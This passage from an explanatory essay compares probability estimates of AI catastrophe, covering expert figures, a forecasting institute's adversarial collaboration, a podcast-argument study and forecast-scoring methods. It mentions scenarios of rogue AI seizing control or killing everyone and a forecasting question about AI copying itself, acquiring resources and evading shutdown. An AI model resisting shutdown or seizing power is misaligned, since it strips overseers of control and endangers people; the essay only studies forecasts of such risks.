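| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | Humanity does not survive | 50 years | 80% |

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest. Part of that gap reflects a real difference of opinion, since Critch thinks humanity will probably not survive and Aaronson thinks AI is very unlikely to end it. The rest of the table is harder to interpret because the five people were estimating different events.

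Wildeford shows how much the choice of event can matter. AI Impacts reproduces an earlier breakdown of his, in which he divided the possible futures up to 2100 into thirteen scenarios. Five of them are catastrophes caused by AI:

- A rogue AI system takes control of the world: 13%.
- AI broadly shares human values, but people use it in ways that abuse animals or digital minds on an existential scale: 7%.
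- A group of people uses AI to take over the world: 4%.
- A rogue AI system kills everyone: 1%.
- A group of people uses AI to take over and ends up killing everyone: 0.2%.

These add up to about 25%, but extinction accounts for only 1.2 percentage points. Wildeford's figure for existential catastrophe was twelve times Aaronson's 2%, but for extinction alone it was slightly lower than Aaronson's.

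The same breakdown also shows how a shared number can mislead. Wildeford's total matched the 25% that Shlegeris gave for an AI coup. If a coup means that AI systems seize power for themselves, only 14 of Wildeford's 25 percentage points were for that kind of event, and the rest came from what people might do with AI. The two could therefore want different precautions, since research on controlling AI systems would do little about a human dictator who controlled them perfectly.

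### Eight weeks of argument

People's estimates can be compared fairly only if they are for the same event by the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) arranged such a comparison in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree describe each other's views and decide together what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

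The organisers recruited 22 people. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) and two experts on particular risks. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

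Everyone answered the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI, though many writers on AI risk would call that an existential catastrophe.

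The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two summarised each other's positions. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

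| | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two groups' median forecasts began 250 times apart and ended 167 times apart. Most of that narrowing came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had told them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Similarly, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in FRI's earlier tournament had not materially moved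 either side.

The organisers chose people who were far apart, so the factor of 250 does not measure disagreement among experts in general. The ranges also show that "sceptic" and "concerned" are vague words. At the start, the most worried sceptic put the chance at 3%, close to the least worried concerned participant's 4%. The least worried sceptic put it at one in a billion, 30 million times lower than 3%.

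### Did they understand each other?

Readers of the earlier tournament had suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for concern. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants at the end to list the best arguments on both sides, and found that each group's account of the other's case mostly matched the other group's own. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned participants pointed to fast progress, the unsolved problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and commercial pressure to be careless.

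A reader who commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list. That argument was that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right.

The missing argument uses the sceptics' own reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a result depends on six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening given the ones before. The chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 12% if catastrophe needs all six steps, but about 88% if survival needs them. Two people can agree on the arithmetic and the 70% and still end up on opposite sides because they disagree about whether catastrophe or survival is the default.

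### Evidence that would move them

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Nearly all the questions they chose would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For every question they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then worked out the third figure, the risk if the answer was no. If *p* is someone's current credence in catastrophe, *c* the chance of a yes and *y* the risk after a yes, the risk after a no is

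*n* = (*p* − *c* × *y*) / (1 − *c*).

The question that did most to narrow the gap between the two sides was whether an independent evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. She thought a yes was 31.5% likely and would raise her estimate to 30.5%, so a no would lower it to 19.4%. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%. He thought a yes was 15% likely, and his estimate would stay at about 0.2% either way.

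They started 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's probabilities of a yes into a single figure of 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so the answer should bring Yael and Blake about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points. Even this small reduction depends on Yael becoming less worried if the danger does not appear.

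The next table shows five of the questions. Each figure is a group's median, calculated separately, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
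| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, 19% | 2% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25%, 25% | 10% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

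For each group, the most informative of the 2030 questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not just deferring to friends, since something surprising has presumably happened if people whose reasoning they trust change their minds. One of the five researchers in the alignment question is Neel Nanda, who has declined to tell an interviewer his p(doom), so nobody could tell whether his estimate had halved.

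Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a single question about events before 2030 could account for only about 5–10% of the disagreement. This is partly because someone's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would bring the average above 0.1%. Participants also judged the questions one at a time, but several alarming events might well happen together and move a sceptic much further than any one of them would.

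Some of the figures are also rough. The organisers asked about self-copying AI twice in nearly the same words, first as a ten-minute question and then as an hour-long one. The concerned group's median probability of a yes fell from 40% to 25%.

### A wider question, a smaller gap

The same 22 people disagreed much less about some other events.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Higher figure divided by lower |
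|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end of the project | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one severe harm from AI within the next thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% | 1.02 |

"Severe harm" in the third row covers human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below four out of ten. On this question the sceptics were nearly as worried as the concerned group. Both groups also expected, with equal confidence, that AI would outperform people at almost everything by 2100. They mainly disagreed about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

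A journalist could therefore accurately report from the same study either that experts disagree about AI risk by a factor of 167 or that they almost agree. Probabilities show how much people disagree about a particular event. If the event isn't specified, readers can't tell whether a large gap means that one person expects disaster and another doesn't, or that both expect trouble in different centuries.

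Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the gap to four expectations: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will still be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They found two general outlooks behind these expectations. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as humans did to many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

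Commenters on FRI's summary disagreed about what this last difference meant. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a longer argument, while a sceptic can just point out that it has never happened. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but did not help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter thought that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was a strong sign that the argument for high risk was not good enough. The superforecasters' record gives that reply only limited support. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on such forecasting comes from political questions settled within two years, and this question runs to 2100.

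### Arguments on a podcast

The FRI project took eight weeks and needed the cooperation of everyone involved. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first version December 2025, revised September 2026) instead look for the sources of disagreement in what people have already said in public. They used 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which interviews scientists, executives and other public figures at length.

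Large language models broke each guest's case about AI into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did every task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value. They also added unstated premises that the speaker's argument needed.

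The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models judged that 82% of the pairs were contradictory and that one person could hold both views in the remaining 18%. For the contradictory pairs, the models looked for the points where the arguments diverged, then distinguished root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

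People disagreed about some kinds of premise more often than others, as shown by the mismatch between the kinds' shares of the root disagreements and their shares of all the premises.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
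| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what, and few were about values. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the fears are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, with good AI systems defending people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks an existential failure allows no second attempt.

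One weakness of the method is that about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the models had to supply. Two human reviewers found almost nothing to object to in the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they did not check the later judgements about where two arguments divide. Podcast guests may also avoid discussing values in front of a large audience. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover many unstated values, and that FRI's months of direct argument also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes. The second reply is stronger because the two studies used entirely different methods.

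The low share for definitions is consistent with the FRI figures. Podcast guests were arguing about the danger as a whole and seldom disagreed over what a word meant. FRI's participants had to give a probability for one precisely defined event, and changing the event changed the size of the gap. Vague definitions of events matter far more when people compare probabilities than when they compare arguments.

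Koçak and colleagues found the sources of disagreement without using probabilities, which weakens the claim that it takes numbers to expose disagreement. Numbers do make it easier to compare many people's views, since a reader can compare two percentages in seconds. But LeCun and Yampolskiy would still need to explain their reasons before anyone knew which evidence could bring their views closer.

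### The case for a vague sentence

The signers of the 2023 sentence may have had good reason to leave out a number, because people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Many of the FRI sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

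A 0.1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people equals 8.3 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify treating the danger as a priority. So someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% could both sign the 2023 statement in good faith. Printing that range beside the statement would have given opponents something to quote without changing what the signers were asking for.

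The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim in the 2023 statement but praise it for avoiding numbers. So a vague warning can also suit critics, who may prefer disputing the claim itself to disputing a percentage they consider baseless.

The defence is weaker when the action requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth. Based on the median estimates at the end of the FRI project, that is a reduction of 2 percentage points for concerned participants and 0.012 points for sceptics, or 167 times less. If the measure requires almost no sacrifice, both groups will support it. If it delays useful medicines by ten years, the concerned participants may still accept it, but the sceptics probably won't. A coalition built on a vague statement is therefore most likely to split when a government asks its members what they would give up.

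Signers can also keep the shared sentence and publish their own probabilities separately, as Hinton eventually did. The sentence then shows what they agree on, and governments can see from the individual figures where that agreement may end. Requiring signers to give a figure would be a mistake, because it would exclude people such as Nanda, who worry about AI but don't trust their own estimates.

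## How do numbers let forecasts be checked and revised?

When someone publishes a probability, other people can compare it with what happens and with the figure she gives a year later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued for decades that forecasters who use words instead of numbers avoid both comparisons. The tournaments he helped to run produced good evidence about how people forecast elections and wars, but estimates of human extinction are much harder to check.

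### Vague verbiage

Tetlock criticizes "vague verbiage", predictions worded so loosely that no outcome could contradict them. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* quotes him as saying, "Fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong." *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote, gives the typical form: all else being equal, if a country takes a certain path, a certain outcome might follow. If the outcome follows, the forecaster can claim that she saw it coming, and if it doesn't, she can reply that she wrote only "might" or that all else was not equal.

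Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports that Tetlock said at a panel in June that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie, and they risk losing status if they are wrong.

"Serious risk of extinction" is vague in this sense, but a single probability is not much easier to refute. If humanity survives to 2036, Hinton's 10% may still have been right, just as Kent's 65% may have been right although nobody invaded Yugoslavia. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Checking any other figure requires many forecasts and a rule for measuring how far they were from what happened.

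### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Researchers commonly use two such rules. The Brier score counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, squares the gap between that and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the questions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, illustrate it with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. He stayed, so a forecaster who gave that a 60% chance would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If he had fallen, she would have scored (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both answers, staying and falling, which doubles every score.

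The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast that gave Assad a 0.6 probability of staying scored ln 0.6, or −0.51, when he stayed, and would have scored ln 0.4, or −0.92, if he had fallen. Dropping the minus sign turns the score into a penalty, which is easier to compare with the Brier score.

Both rules give forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Under either rule, any answer other than 70% gives her a worse expected score.

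The two rules treat rare events differently, as the penalties for a single question show.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
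| 0% | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

When a rare event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The logarithmic penalty grows by 2.3 for every tenfold drop in the stated probability, and it is infinite for a forecast of 0%, so no later forecasts can offset it. When the event doesn't happen, as is usual, both rules give 1% and 0.1% almost the same score.

### The Good Judgment Project

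From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored four forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score.

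The Good Judgment Project won every year. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of an official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could use classified information. These figures come from the winners, but IARPA supervised the scoring and archived the data for public inspection.

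Because every forecast had a score, the researchers could test what made people accurate. Training in probabilistic reasoning helped, and so did working in teams. Among forecasters' habits, the strongest predictor of accuracy was how often they revised their figures. The researchers also put each year's top 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams. They stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas their results should have slipped back towards the average the following year if they had only been lucky.

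These results come from questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. IARPA's question writers chose this range because nearly everyone gets very easy questions right and nobody can improve at very hard ones. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but they say nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

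### Scoring forecasts written in words

Forecasts without numbers can also be scored, although *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* concludes that only numbers can give forecasters a track record. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) scored forecasts from 14 documents about international politics by inferring probabilities for them. Nine of the documents came from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three came from Jane's, a publisher of military information, and two were US national estimates. One Stratfor forecast, for example, gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts.

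The researchers listed the 237 events that the documents predicted without conditions. For each event, three to six experienced readers estimated the probability that the document implied, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who had not seen the documents, investigated whether each event had happened. They could determine this for 187 of the 237, and the researchers scored those predictions as if the documents had stated the averaged probabilities.

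The inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with about 15 points for political experts who had given Tetlock numerical forecasts in earlier studies. The documents' forecasts were therefore at least as well calibrated as the experts', although the questions were different.

Inferring probabilities from a document's wording has problems that explicit numbers would avoid. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62% for the same documents. Three readers inferred 30%, 50% and 70% from a single sentence about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the two people who investigated disagreed about whether Turkey had done so. When two investigators both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Averaging over many events smooths out such differences, but the average measures what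 readers took from a document, which may not be what its writers believed. If readers inferred probabilities from one scientist's "serious risk" of extinction, we would learn more about how they interpret the phrase than about what the scientist believed.

### Revising a credence

Numbers also let people work out how far new evidence should move them. The rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

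The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an alarming test result would have a 60% chance of appearing if an AI catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would then be 3.

Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. If she then sees a result that is three times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't, her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Counting futures gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible futures, she thinks 100 end in catastrophe. The result appears in 60 of those and in 180 of the other 900, so 60 of the 240 futures with the result end in catastrophe.

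Someone with a credence of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. The same result raises those odds to 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Both people tripled their odds, so they agreed about how strong the evidence was, even though the first person's credence rose by 15 percentage points and the second's by only 0.2. A journalist who compared the percentage-point changes might wrongly conclude that the second person had ignored the evidence. Five independent results of that strength would raise a credence of 0.1% to about 20%. Evidence about AI is seldom independent, because one company's surprising result makes a similar result from another company less surprising.

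Not seeing the result is also evidence. The chance of not seeing it is 40% if a catastrophe is coming and 80% if not, so its absence halves the odds of catastrophe and lowers the first person's probability from 10% to about 5%. Someone who says that the result would alarm her, but that its absence would not reassure her at all, is making a mistake she might never notice if she thought only in words such as "worried".

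Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That shift multiplies the odds by 11, but a briefer could honestly have called a pandemic "unlikely" at both 1% and 10%. They also ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if he had known the briefers' past scores.

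### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

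Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Among them, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, which Kestin and Soares calculated using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average better reflects the change, because a few people near the middle can push the median into the next range.

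| How much people had heard about AI risk | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The survey also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 sentence about making the risk of extinction a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%, so the change also showed up in a question that didn't ask for a probability. But someone who already strongly agreed could not show that she had become more worried. The probability question would also have missed a fall from 4% to 0.01%, because both are in its lowest range, where much of the disagreement about AI lies.

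The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was 50%. AI researchers gave 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to report more worry after an hour with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

The survey measured how far people moved, but not whether they were right to. A listener who went from 50% to 70% multiplied her odds by 7/3. That is reasonable only if she was 7/3 times as likely to hear so convincing a case if AI really is that dangerous as if it isn't. A skilled advocate can be convincing in either case, so listeners should move less than his arguments seem to warrant, unless they can check those arguments for themselves. The experts' results fit this, as only two of the ten moved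 at all, and most had presumably heard the case before.

### The overestimate that nobody would notice

Forecasts of extinction cannot be scored in time to be useful. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives to 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.105, and one who gave it 0% will receive none. Survival would be only weak evidence for the second forecaster over the first, by a ratio of 10 to 9, because the first also gave it a 90% chance.

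Forecasters might instead earn trust through their record on other questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such a record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, under these assumptions:

- F and G answer two separate sets of questions.
- In both sets, the true chances of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
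- F always states the true chance. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would say 1% for an event with a chance of one in a million.

F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each must answer before F has a 95% chance of a better score. G errs only on the one question in 100 whose true chance is below 1%, and her error there worsens her expected logarithmic score by something on the order of 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, F's advantage is therefore on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. F's advantage therefore becomes visible after something like 1/0.0001², or a hundred million, questions. With the Brier score it takes about a trillion.

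These rough figures leave out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion questions for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score, so the argument doesn't depend on the rounding.

It does depend on the first two assumptions. F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get luckier questions, and the comparison must average out that luck too. If both answered the same questions, with chances still spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 110,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. Most of those would still be wasted on events where F and G agree.

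A fairer test would use only rare events. Suppose that both forecasters answer the same questions, that every event has a true chance of 0.5%, and that F says 0.5% while G says 1%. Each event that happens lowers F's logarithmic score by 0.693 relative to G's, and each event that doesn't happen raises it by about 0.005. F therefore wins as long as fewer than about 0.72% of the events happen. A reliable test needs roughly 2,700 questions. About 13 or 14 of the events should then happen, and F wins if 19 or fewer do, which has a chance of about 95%. If the true chance were 1%, as G says, about 27 should happen and G would probably win. A much smaller set would prove little, because probably none of the events would happen and F would win whether or not 0.5% was right.

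So the hundred million comes mostly from how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the comparison. A tournament with 2,700 well-chosen questions would be expensive but possible. Larger errors would be even easier to catch. If 300 events that a forecaster put at 1% all fail to happen, she has probably been overestimating, because the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if her forecasts were right.

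Even a test like this would do little to settle disputes about AI catastrophe. Its questions would have to be answerable within a few years, such as whether a stable country will have a coup or a large bank will collapse. A forecaster could be accurate on all of those and still overestimate the risk from AI a thousandfold, because nobody has a track record of forecasting events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts elections very well and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

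The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have criticized the superforecasting research for similar reasons, arguing that success in tournaments reveals little about extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues say these critics fear that it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated on such risks. They reply that the critics also dismiss some stories of disaster as frivolous, which requires judging how probable those stories are. This reply shows that everyone has to make such judgements, but it does not show that anyone makes them well.

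### Forecasting nearer events in AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. These events are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster who has predicted several of them well gives people some reason to trust her next forecast. But it is hard to choose events that are both clear and important. As an example, they cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast was 96%, but the question's definition of human intelligence relied on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak for the answer to mean much for policy.

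In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about dangers to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their forecasts on the first 38 questions to have answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
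|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives a figure about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, this likelihood ratio would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The true ratio is smaller because the results all reflect the same rapid improvement. But nobody could have made even this rough comparison if both groups had used only words such as "unlikely".

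Despite this mistake, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

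For AI catastrophe, it matters whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. Skill may not transfer, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a link. Either way, the most accurate forecasters can't settle the dispute, because they disagree too.

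The mistakes about AI still bear on timing. The sceptics in the later project expected AI to become the main force shaping the future, but centuries later than the concerned participants did. Sceptics who have seen AI advance much faster than they predicted have some reason to bring that date forward, and perhaps to raise their estimates of the risk this century. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

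### Forecasting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. They recommend reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser divides strong forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. The organiser can then score forecasts without waiting to see whether the event happens.

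*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why rewarding people for matching each other's answers might elicit honest ones. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all writing zero, by all writing 100 million after a quick search, or by all writing 500 million after careful modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them will model carefully, and expects careful modelling to lead to the same answer, the best strategy is to model carefully too.

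A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices and the number of COVID-19 cases on 30 June. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal group competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both beat the random-draw group. On a second measure, which used the full range of outcomes that people had given, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy but still better than the random-draw group.

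The experiment shows that people try harder to find the truth when they expect good forecasters to have found it. The method is much weaker when careful work leads to different answers. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were still far apart at the end. A concerned participant whose prize depended on predicting the sceptics' median should have written something close to their 0.12%, whatever she believed. Her answer would show that she understood the sceptics, which is worth knowing, but not which side was right.

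Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that estimates could move closer together without anyone learning anything about AI. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for long-term questions, and its medians are now public. Participants in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, because they would expect everyone else to do the same.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also state in advance how much a particular event would change her forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute used such questions in its adversarial collaboration, and its researchers published another case study on AI risk, *Conditional Trees*, in August 2024. Yael, the concerned participant in the earlier example, said she would go from 22.9% to 30.5% if an evaluator made the finding about self-copying AI by the end of 2030. This means she considered the finding about 1.5 times as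 likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, which is much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from someone so worried.

By 2031 other people will be able to score the probability that a forecaster like Yael gave to the finding, and to check whether she revised her estimate as much as she said she would. They still won't be able to score the 30.5%, so a conditional forecast can show whether she is consistent, but not whether her estimate of the danger is right. The gain is modest, but it prevents her from deciding afterwards that an event she had called important meant nothing.

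People can easily misread conditional forecasts as claims about cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks than if it doesn't. She may be sure that masks save lives but think a government is most likely to require them when many people are dying. Similarly, a forecaster might give AI catastrophe a higher probability if governments sign a strict treaty than if they don't, because she thinks only a frightening accident would persuade them to sign. A reader could wrongly conclude that she thinks treaties are dangerous.

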